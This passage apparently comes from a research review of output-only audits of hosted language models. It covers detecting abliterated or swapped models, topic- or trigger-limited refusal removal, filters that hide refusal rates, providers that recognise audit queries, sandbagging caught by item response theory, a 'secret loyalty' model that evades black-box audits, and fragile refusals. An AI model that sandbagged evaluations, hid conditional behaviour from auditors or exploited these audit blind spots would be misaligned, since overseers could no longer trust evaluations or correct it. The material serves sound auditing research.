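It is harder to predict how far the first token's probabilities would move. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* set a limit of 0.1 on this movement, measured as KL divergence (how far apart two sets of probabilities are). A shift from 50:50 to about 71:29 between two tokens would just reach that limit. In the laboratory, the log-probability method could probably detect a shift of this size.

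Answers to harmless prompts might not reveal the edit on live services, because the researchers used a stricter rule there to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only if S, the average difference in log probability, exceeded 1.0. If the provider returned only the two tokens in the example, S would be about 0.45, too small to count. So the laboratory figures may overstate what continuous monitoring would catch.

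The rest of an answer may still change when its first token doesn't. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that edits with little effect on first-token probabilities could reduce a model's abilities.

### Getting similar sensitivity from text

Most providers don't return token probabilities, so the method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses only the text of the answers. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. Under softmax, the odds between two tokens with logits z₁ and z₂ are exp((z₁ − z₂) / T), so at a low temperature T, a tiny difference between the logits changes the odds greatly.

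Suppose an edit moves two tied logits apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need over 300,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its odds rise to e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. The model then gives the same first token almost every time, which the auditor can see from a few answers.

The standard version of the method sends five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model with a perfect tie would, by chance, give the same token all three times for a quarter of the prompts, but would do so for all five only about once in 1,000 checks. Several prompts with a few answers each therefore work better than one prompt with many answers.

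The researchers tested the method on altered versions of nine models. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the next-best text-only method at that price. For models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, its AUROC was 0.87.

The mathematical argument for the method gives weaker support for detecting abliteration than for detecting other changes. It shows that at very low temperatures a small change in the weights becomes easy to detect if it affects the two tied tokens differently, as a random change almost certainly will. But people who abliterate models look for an edit that disturbs harmless answers as little as possible, so the edit isn't random and could have an unusually small effect on the tie.

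Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also searched 131 live endpoints for nearly tied prompts and found at least one for 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. In one case, they learned from the host's public changelog that Together AI had begun redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to a newer one with twice as many parameters. Without the changelog, they would have known only that the answers had changed.

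### Audits for a swapped model

Customers may not mind some of the changes that such sensitive tests detect. Substitution audits aim more narrowly to find out whether a provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for relays, which are companies that pass customers' requests to other providers. The auditor asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to another.

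Suppose the reference model chooses the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the served model chooses it in 20 of 50. If both had the same preference, the best estimate of how often they choose 7 would be 620 out of 1,050, or 59%. The auditor would then expect about 29.5 sevens from the served model instead of 20. A chi-squared test squares each gap between an actual and an expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. It gives a p-value of 0.005, so if the preferences were the same, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large in about 1 of 200 audits.

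The audit uses five prompts and combines their p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest, so one revealing prompt can be enough to flag the model. For example, if one prompt gives a p-value of 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.025, which is below the 5% threshold.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible swaps among 16 models, using 250 requests per audit. The audit clearly distinguished swapped models from correctly served ones, even when the advertised model and its replacement belonged to the same family. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the audit's decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than 5 cents.

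Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the model for random numbers or strings instead. They designed their audit to ignore changes in temperature, because these don't save the provider money. The audit can estimate what fraction of the answers came from another model. In one experiment, the estimate was 0.53 when the researchers swapped the base model and 0.04 when they only changed the temperature.

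An abliterated copy of the right model might fall between the two, and could well be near the lower end, because its weights have changed but it is still a very close relative of the original. When Zhang and colleagues paired 17 commercial and open models in every possible order, 54 of the 272 pairs were too alike for the audit to separate reliably, including close relatives within the Qwen3 family. An abliterated copy costs as much to run as the original, so a provider wouldn't save money by serving it. Removing refusal is therefore not the kind of cheating this audit is meant to catch.

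The audit ignores temperature, but other routine differences can still affect it. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that served the same open-weight model, the audit distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. Miao and colleagues found that a different configuration, such as a changed system prompt, could make their test flag the correct model. They acknowledge that the test alone can't show whether a discrepancy comes from a swapped model, an added search tool or another change in the serving software.

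Model swaps seem to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that about 45.8% of such resellers' endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint that claimed to serve GPT-5 appeared to be serving GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. A reseller's customer may therefore get a model that refuses quite different requests from the advertised one, even though nobody has edited either model.

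### What would an alarm mean?

None of these experiments with change tests and substitution audits included a refusal-ablated model. They covered fine-tuning, pruning, random noise, quantization, watermarks, changed settings and swapped models. It's reasonable to infer that the two most sensitive methods would react to ablation, but nobody yet knows how often they would miss it.

Miao and colleagues can identify a substitute by finding which of several candidate models makes the served model's answers most probable. If the advertised model has open weights, an auditor could try to make this test more specific by abliterating a copy and adding it to the candidates. This would work only if the copy's choices of numbers and colours differed measurably from the original's. It might also fail if the provider had used a different abliteration method, or if a fine-tuned version that wasn't among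 the candidates gave similar answers.

Without such a comparison, the auditor has to consider how often models change for other reasons. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 at the hosting company Fireworks. At one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens.

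Suppose one endpoint in 100 switches to an abliterated copy each year, and the test catches every switch. A group of 100 endpoints would then produce about 86 alarms from other causes and one from abliteration, so an auditor who blamed abliteration for every alarm would be wrong almost 99% of the time. A more sensitive test would raise that error rate, because it would detect more of the other changes.

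The auditor can still use an alarm to decide when to look more closely, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend. For refusal, the auditor could then run the test with 20 harmful prompts. Running that test only after the first one detects a change, which would be about once a year, rather than daily would cut its yearly chance of a false alarm from 11% to roughly 0.03%. But the auditor would not catch any removal of refusal that the first test missed.

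## When does removal escape an output-only audit?

An output-only audit can overlook missing refusals for two reasons. Its prompts may not include the requests that the edit affected, or the answers it receives may differ from those the model would give a customer. The 20-prompt test catches a broad removal because almost any harmful prompt exposes it. The test is much weaker if the model has stopped refusing only on one topic or under one condition, if filters hide the model's behaviour, or if the provider treats auditors differently from customers. (An intact model that would be easy to edit also passes, but nobody has removed anything from it yet.)

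### Removal limited to one topic

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) studied 24 open models and found a few in which an edit could remove refusal mainly for one category of harmful request.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of a large pool of harmful prompts. An edit then makes it answer every prompt on one topic, which accounts for 2% of the pool. The overall refusal rate falls to 0.98 × 98%, or about 96%. If the auditor measures the rate for both the served model and a reference model, the number of prompts needed for each is

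n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The answer is about 1,180 prompts per model. The number is so large because 98% of the prompts have nothing to do with the edit and only add noise.

Sending the same prompts to both models helps if their answers are otherwise consistent. If the results differed only on the affected topic, about 400 prompts would usually produce enough differences, all in the same direction, to rule out chance. But a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent one set of harmful prompts to the same endpoints repeatedly, and the typical endpoint's results differed on 2.8% of the prompts. That is more than the 2% difference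 the auditor is looking for, and with that much noise the auditor would again need almost 1,000 prompts.

Testing each topic separately works much better. On the affected topic, the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to zero, so five prompts on that topic are enough to detect the change. An auditor could divide harmful requests into 50 topics, send five prompts on each, and flag the model if it refused fewer than three of the five on any topic. This audit takes 250 prompts and would always detect the edit in the example. It would wrongly flag an unaltered model about once in 250 audits if the model normally refuses 98% of prompts on every topic. Real models refuse some topics less often than others, so the auditor would need a reference rate for each topic.

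The auditor's list must also include the affected topic. For unlisted topics, the auditor has to rely on random prompts from a broad pool, which give only a loose guarantee. Suppose a model refuses all 300 prompts in a random sample. If it would answer a share f of the pool, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model answers less than about 1% of the pool. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Neither limit covers requests missing from the pool.

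Shorter tests make narrow removal harder to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate its score on several benchmarks with hundreds of prompts or more. This reduced the cost by 97% to 99%. Such a test works because a model that refuses one harmful prompt tends to refuse similar ones. This pattern no longer holds when a model has lost its refusals on a single topic.

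### Behaviour that appears only under a condition

A model might refuse normally except in a particular situation, such as with a certain kind of user. Ordinary abliteration doesn't produce this pattern, because the edited weights apply to every prompt. The closest evidence is about a behaviour that researchers added to a model, so it applies to removing refusal only by analogy.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes Qwen2.5 models of three sizes trained to have a "secret loyalty" to one politician. The models were meant to encourage extreme actions, such as political violence, when a user with extreme views wanted to help that politician, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. In new test conversations, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time when these conditions were met. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the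 same politician without the extreme intent, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five fixed techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the first words of its answer for it, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level, and checked by hand every response that an automatic judge flagged. The table gives the highest detection rate for any technique on the three main models.

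| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | Reported separately |

A single result of zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But every technique gave zero on every model at the first three levels, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Knowing the condition didn't help by itself, probably because the prompts also had to mention the right politician.

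Lamerton and Roger treat level 5 separately because the auditor already knows the behaviour and only has to confirm it. They used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, to run 20 conversations with each model. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of them, depending on the model's size. However, the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any of this training. Even a fully informed auditor would therefore need a comparison to interpret the result. In one such comparison, the researchers substituted four other politicians for the one the model was trained to favour. Using the fixed techniques, they detected loyalty to the trained politician in 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses and to the others in 4% to 8%.

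An auditor looking for missing refusals has one advantage over an auditor looking for a secret loyalty, which is knowing that the behaviour to look for is a harmful answer. The auditor still doesn't know the condition under which the model will give one. If that condition occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts the auditor might send, an audit with 300 prompts has a 3% chance of including it.

The auditor can respond by testing plausible conditions one at a time. Lamerton and Roger suggest something similar for loyalties, where the auditor would have to try every combination of condition and beneficiary. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations. Testing for missing refusals doesn't involve a beneficiary, so 50 conditions would take only 1,000. As with topics, the test can find the removal only if the list includes the right condition.

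Checking the training data worked better in the experiment. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 1/8 of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating came from that part, compared with one of three when the share was 1/32. But an outside auditor rarely has the training data, and abliteration involves no further training, so it produces no new data to check.

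A sensitive change test might also flag a model with a conditional behaviour. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, and it would be difficult because the models were trained to keep their ordinary answers close to those of the original models. The average KL divergence on ordinary conversations was below 0.005 for all three models.

### Filters that hide whether the model refuses

A good filter can make a model that rarely refuses harmful prompts appear to refuse nearly all of them. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a model on 720 harmful prompts, and it answered 73.2% of them with no filter. The share fell to 2.4% when a filter called Jev screened each prompt before the model received it. An auditor who saw only whether a harmful answer came back would have put the model's refusal rate at nearly 98%, although it refused only about a quarter of the prompts without the filter.

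The filter stopped about 97% of the answers that the model would otherwise have given. Suppose it did the same for two versions of another model, an intact one that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and an abliterated one that refuses 10%. Behind the filter, the intact version would answer about 0.16% of harmful prompts and the abliterated one about 2.9%. Without the filter, an auditor could tell the two apart with five prompts. With it, the auditor would need about 100 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer from the abliterated version. One harmful answer would be weak evidence, since the intact version would have a 15% chance of giving at least one in 100 prompts.

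Over-refusal also becomes a poor clue to removal. In the Jev experiment, the filter caused most refusals of harmless requests, so a system might keep refusing them after its model had stopped doing so.

An auditor can sometimes tell from the form of a refusal whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that work with both text and images, counts a blocked request or an error message as a system-level refusal and a written refusal as a model-level one. This method fails if the filter returns an apology that reads like the model's own.

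The Jev researchers could separate the two reliably because they ran the whole system. They recorded how many prompts the filter blocked, how many the model refused, how many answers a second filter blocked, and how many answers reached the user. A regulator could ask a provider for the same four counts, but it would have to rely on the provider's records. Testing with the filters switched off, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, would be more direct. An auditor without that access can still run change tests with harmless prompts.

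A filter that masks the removal still protects a customer who uses only the filtered service. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the provider may offer the same model elsewhere without the filter, and because the model is likely to answer any harmful request that the filter misses.

### Providers who treat auditors differently

An audit is also unreliable if the provider can recognise it and respond with special care. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside language models. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made its platform look cleaner than it was.

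An audit that uses a public list of harmful prompts has the same weakness. If the model refuses them all, the auditor learns only that it refuses those prompts during an audit, not how it responds to customers' requests. Cai and colleagues note that any test with known, fixed questions has this problem. Token probabilities don't solve it, because they describe only the answers that the auditor receives.

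*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could notice specially constructed queries. Some change tests are especially easy to recognise because their queries don't look much like ordinary use, such as a single letter sent every hour or a long series of requests for random numbers.

A provider might also serve an altered model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing lost nearly all its power when 20% of the answers came from a quantized model and the rest from the original. Counting refusals should detect this kind of mixing more reliably. If a fifth of the requests went to a copy that refused 10% of harmful prompts instead of 95%, the overall refusal rate would fall from 95% to 78%. An auditor would need about 35 prompts to have a 90% chance of detecting that drop, with a false positive rate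 of 5%.

**Unpredictable prompts.** The auditor can write new prompts for each audit and send them from an ordinary customer's account. This assumes that neither the account nor the prompts look unusual, which is harder to arrange when the prompts are harmful. New prompts also have no established refusal rate, so the auditor has to send them to a reference model as well. The rank-based test avoids conspicuous queries by comparing answers to shared prompts, but it also needs a certified reference copy and was designed for open-weight models. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that uses harmless factual questions, which are less conspicuous but don't measure refusal. It treats a failure only as a sign that the service is inconsistent with the reference endpoint under the conditions tested.

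**Hidden verification queries.** The auditor can first collect the answers to a few prompts as an ordinary customer, then include the same prompts in the official audit. If the system answered a harmful prompt for the customer but refuses it for the auditor, the provider may be treating them differently. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching a manipulation as

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

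where n is the number of prompts in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider has changed, k is the number of verification queries, and q is the probability that the provider doesn't recognise one of them.

To make an abliterated model look intact, a provider might have to change 85% of the answers. If q is 0.8, five verification queries would expose the changes 99.7% of the time. To hide a removal that affects 2% of prompts, the provider would have to change only 2% of the answers. With the same q, five queries would expose those changes 8% of the time, and 50 queries would expose them 55% of the time.

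The formula treats a single mismatch as proof, which makes sense for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, but a hosted language model is less consistent. If a model's answers to the same prompt differ 2.8% of the time, as in the endpoints that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 50 verification queries would produce at least one mismatch in 76% of audits of an honest provider. The auditor would have to require several mismatches as proof, which makes small manipulations even harder to catch.

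**Oblivious audits.** Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide which answers the auditor looks at:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate prompts.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the results with a cryptographic digest, a short code that would expose any later change.
3. The auditor retrieves the results for a random subset by private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one.

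The provider can't tailor its answers to the subset, so it would have to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. The researchers calculated the effect for fairness audits, in which a provider tries to hide that its classifier treats two groups differently. In a dataset about criminal defendants, hiding half of a racial disparity would require changing 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. With 50 verification queries, the probability of exposing the provider rose from 68% in the ordinary audit to 90% in the oblivious one. In a dataset about hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

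Hiding the subset takes little time and doesn't require the provider to change its model. Retrieving a result from a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds. However, the provider has to cooperate, so the method suits a regulator better than a customer. The candidate set also has to resemble the requests that customers send. The provider knows every prompt in the set, so it could take special care with all of them. Only the verification queries would then expose it.

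Godinot and colleagues worked with yes-or-no classifiers. They expect the method to extend to other measures, but they haven't tested it on a language model's refusals. An auditor of refusals would probably want the full answers, because a provider that supplied only "refused" or "answered" would be judging its own model's responses.

Trusted hardware would give a stronger guarantee than any of these methods. It runs the model in a protected part of the processor, which can certify the code and weights in use. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this slowed an 8-billion-parameter model's output by less than 3%. But providers would have to adopt the hardware, and auditors would have to trust its manufacturer. An audit that relied on such certificates would not be output-only.

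### Looking for irregular patterns of refusal

A model that becomes more cautious only during parts of an audit may refuse an unusual combination of prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for such combinations with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to analyse exam answers. They fitted it to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For a harmful prompt, the theory gives the probability that a model refuses as

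P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall strictness, b is the strictness at which a model refuses this prompt half the time, and a measures how sharply refusal depends on strictness. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and two prompts have a = 2. The model should refuse the first prompt 98% of the time if its b is −1, and the second 12% of the time if its b is 2. A model that answers several prompts like the first and refuses several like the second has an improbable pattern, even if its total number of refusals looks normal.

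The researchers tested this on sandbagging, which means deliberately behaving differently in an evaluation. Their system prompts told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some applied to every request, some only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The table shows how often each test detected the change.

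| Test | Reference information needed | Caution in one category | Caution after a trigger phrase | Caution on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-fit (is the pattern of refusals improbable?) | Each prompt's a and b | 90% | 97% | 35% |
| Ability shift (has overall strictness changed?) | Also an earlier estimate of the model's θ | Not reported | Not reported | 84% |
| Both tests together | All of the above | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

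The two tests detect different kinds of caution. A model that is cautious on every prompt has the same pattern as an ordinary, stricter model, so only a comparison with its past behaviour reveals the change. Selective caution barely changes the model's overall strictness but makes its pattern irregular. The percentages are rough because each kind of caution had only about 30 test runs.

A third test, which requires the most information, uses the claimed model's stored answers to the same prompts. When the researchers queried 16 endpoints again with 500 prompts each, the test correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Stored answers can also reveal changes over time. One endpoint's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of questions about common misconceptions, while the researchers expected 2.0% by chance.

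Person-fit is attractive for auditing proprietary models because it needs no copy or earlier record of the model. It might detect a narrow removal, since the model would answer some prompts that equally strict models nearly always refuse. It would probably be less useful for a broad removal, because the altered model could resemble an ordinary, more permissive one. Neither prediction has been tested, because the experiments made models more cautious, not less, and none of the models in the sandbagging tests was abliterated.

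The researchers also set person-fit's false positive rate at 10%, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

Person-fit also conflicts with the advice to use unpredictable prompts. Its difficulty estimates come from giving the same prompts to many models, and a provider could recognise the published prompt sets. An auditor could keep a private set, but would first have to measure its difficulty on many models. Unless the auditor ran those models locally, their providers would see the prompts before the audit began.

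## Can outputs show how close a model is to losing its refusals?

Ordinary outputs can't show how close a model is to losing its refusals. A refusal rate measures how a model behaves with its current weights, and two models that refuse every prompt in an audit may differ greatly in how much they must be changed before they comply. To measure this fragility, researchers change the model slightly, usually by altering its activations or training it a little further, and then check whether it still refuses. An auditor who can only send prompts usually can't make such changes.

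### Models built to refuse until someone pushes them

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) define the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that tests of an unchanged model can certify and the weakness that appears when someone intervenes on the model. To show that this gap can exist, they fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to keep refusing in normal use but comply when someone adds one fixed vector to the activations at a middle layer. The vector is only 6% as long as the average activation there.

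The researchers first tested these fragile copies as an outside auditor would. The copies complied with 0%, 0% and 5% of 60 harmful requests, and the originals with 0%, 2% and 13%. On 25 harmless prompts, the number each copy answered differed from its original's by at most one. An auditor might have concluded that the copies were slightly safer.

The results on jailbreaks are less clear, because the researchers used only 15 prompts. The Llama copy complied with five and its original with none. If the two were equally vulnerable, all five disagreements would fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to chance, partly because the Gemma copy did better than its original. But a sixth disagreement on the same side would have lowered the probability to 3.1%, so a larger set of jailbreaks might have distinguished the Llama copy from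 its original.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell the original model's refusals from compliant answers. It worked almost perfectly on both the originals and the copies, so it didn't reveal that the copies were fragile either. The probe read activations from the answers, but the copies differed most from the originals at the end of the prompt. There, the copies' middle-layer activations closely resembled those of a model trained to comply with harmful requests, even when the copies went on to refuse.

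The copies and originals behaved differently once the researchers intervened. For each of 100 harmful prompts, a program searched for a change to the middle-layer activations that would make the model comply. The change could be no larger than the fixed vector, and the program had no access to that vector. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned every model on harmful answers and checked its compliance every five steps.

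| Test | Gemma: original → copy | Llama: original → copy | Qwen: original → copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance after the targeted change | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Compliance after a random change of the same size | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Average fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The fine-tuning data in the table came from the same collection the researchers used to build the copies. With data from an unrelated collection, the copies still lost their refusals sooner than the originals, although the Gemma copy took longer than it did in the table (13.3 steps, compared with 20 for its original).

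Each step used four examples, so in the runs shown in the table, the copies needed at most 20 harmful examples and the originals needed 40 to 100. That difference hardly matters to someone determined to remove refusal. The originals were fragile under this test too, even though they refused nearly all direct requests.

The sensitive change tests described earlier might flag a fragile copy, because its weights differ from the original's, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try them. A positive result would show only that the model had changed, and the tests would miss a model that was already fragile when its developer released it.

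### Scoring fragility

Counting compliant answers shows whether a push succeeded but not how much safety the model lost for a push of a given size. Jiang and colleagues therefore define a Latent Vulnerability Score. For one prompt, it is

LVS = max(S − S′, 0) / (log(1 + d) + 0.0001)

Here S is the harmlessness score that a separate model gives the normal answer, S′ is the score of the answer after the push, and d is the length of the push. A higher score means a safer answer. The small constant keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero.

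Suppose a push of length 1 lowers one model's harmlessness score from 0.9 to 0.4. Its LVS is 0.5 / log 2, or about 0.72. If it took a push of length 4 to lower a second model's score by the same amount, that model's LVS would be 0.5 / log 5, or about 0.31. The first model is more fragile because a smaller push caused the same drop in its score.

At the middle layer, the median score over 24 prompts rose from 0.22 in the original Gemma to 0.56 in its copy, from 0.23 to 0.71 in Llama, and from 0.08 to 0.22 in Qwen. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because the uncertainty range for the prompt-by-prompt difference between the Qwen models included zero.

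A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, because a model that already complies with harmful requests has no refusals left to lose and scores close to zero. An abliterated model probably would too, so an auditor has to read the score alongside the ordinary refusal rate. The score also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so it can't rank models from different families. As with refusal rates, the most useful comparison is with a trusted original version of the same model.

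The model that rates harmlessness can also miss failures. When the researchers pushed the last layer of the Qwen copy, the LVS was zero, but a separate judge found that the copy had complied with 25% of the prompts.

### Why compare with a random push?

Untargeted disturbances can also break down a model's refusals. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations at every layer of several open models. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. Qwen 2.5 was an exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to nonsense or no answer.

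A targeted push therefore needs a random control of the same size, just as ablation does. Random pushes the size of the fixed vector produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts in any of Jiang and colleagues' original models or copies, so most of the targeted effect depended on the direction of the push.

Larger pushes can make this comparison uninformative. With a random push four times as long as the fixed vector, the Qwen copy complied with up to 92% of prompts, depending on the layer. A researcher who tested only a targeted push of that size could mistake general disruption for a specific weakness.

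Steering a model along the direction for some other trait isn't necessarily a neutral control, because it can also weaken refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Across the models and traits in that study, the effect on safety was related to how much the trait's direction overlapped with the refusal direction.

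The geometry of a model's activations may explain why small random pushes to them often have little effect. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that activations in Llama 3 8B fall into separate regions for refusal and compliance. It also found signs that later layers move disturbed activations back towards regions that occur with ordinary text. A small random push might therefore fade before it affects the answer, while a targeted one could move the activation into the compliance region. The researchers didn't test this explanation on fragile models.

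### Are released models this fragile?

Jiang and colleagues built their copies to prove that an audit gap can exist, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also looked for the gap in five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them safety-trained and one modified to comply. They shifted each model's activations along the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

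Among the safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5 7B responded measurably more to the targeted push than to a random one. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts after a 6% targeted push, compared with 8 after a random push of the same size. Llama 3 8B complied with about 8% of the prompts after the targeted push, and Gemma 2 9B complied with none.

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B both lost nearly all their refusals to directional ablation in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues and by Nakamura, so those last two results don't show that the models are robust. Ablation deletes the whole component along a direction, at many layers, whereas the survey applied a small push at one layer. The studies also used different prompts and judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

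How close a model is to losing its refusals therefore depends on the intervention. An auditor who wants to know whether people could abliterate a model should try abliterating it rather than infer the answer from a different intervention.

### Traces of earlier training

A model's training history can affect how easily it loses its refusals, even when its current behaviour does not reveal that history. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes. In each pair, one model received only safety training, while the other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. After training, both kinds of model complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful test prompts on average.

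The researchers gave both models further training on harmful answers and measured how often they complied. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Training history | Before further training | After 200 harmful examples | After 800 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Safety training only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 billion | Harmful training first | 0.4% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
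| 4 billion | Safety training only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| 4 billion | Harmful training first | 0.0% | 44.8% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | Safety training only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 49.5% |
| 7 billion | Harmful training first | 0.0% | 47.3% | 54.4% |

After 200 examples, compliance had risen 4 to 12 percentage points more in models with earlier harmful training than in models that had received only safety training. The difference in the largest model was small compared with the variation between training runs, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it had disappeared by 800 examples. The models with only safety training also lost many of their refusals, so earlier harmful training somewhat increased a loss that would have happened without it.

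Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of this history inside the models before any further training. Their method, DangerLens, lists the 20 words or word pieces most strongly associated with the activations at each layer. Another language model then counts how many name a concrete harmful goal or a means of achieving it. For example, the 20 might include "credentials" while a model is refusing a request about unauthorised access.

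The models with earlier harmful training had more such words on average, but the difference was at most about 0.1 of a word out of 20 at any model size. When the researchers translated the activations with a simpler method, the difference disappeared in the smallest model and shrank in the others. The 4-billion-parameter model had both the largest internal difference and the largest early difference in compliance, but three model sizes are too few to show that one predicts the other.

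Something similar can happen in neural networks trained for other tasks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 experiments on pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike but kept measurable internal differences. In one test, these differences persisted through 50,000 further training updates.

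### Can jailbreaks or token probabilities give a clue?

An auditor who sees only outputs can't change a model's activations but can try jailbreaks, and a model that is fragile to activation changes may also be easier to jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an automated search for text that would make Llama comply when added to a harmful request. Across 25 requests, the attack succeeded on 52% with the fragile copy and 16% with the original. But the search needs the model's weights to work out which tokens to try, and the researchers ran it on only one of their three architectures.

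Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to lose dangerous biological knowledge. They attacked each version with prompts and with changes to its activations or weights. Versions that were more vulnerable to several kinds of internal change also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts.

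That correlation gives an output-only auditor a rough clue, but prompt attacks can miss large differences in robustness. On a multiple-choice biology test where the original Llama scored 70%, two of the altered versions looked about equally robust under the best prompt attack, scoring 28% and 29%. Under the best internal attack, they scored 66% and 36%. The more resistant version also wrote poorly, so it wasn't a practical success. For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack.

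The evidence for refusal itself is weaker. Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which were trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of internal attacks and the success of their main set of prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of internal attacks did correlate with that of a separate commercial jailbreak that works over several turns of conversation.

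Token probabilities may be another clue, since a model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than comply might be easier to push into complying. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the total probability of a set of refusal openings in five models. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. These figures show a loss that had already happened, but they don't establish that the model starting at 0.52 was easier to change than the one at 0.92. Jiang and colleagues judged only generated text, so their experiments don't show whether token probabilities would have revealed the fragile copies.

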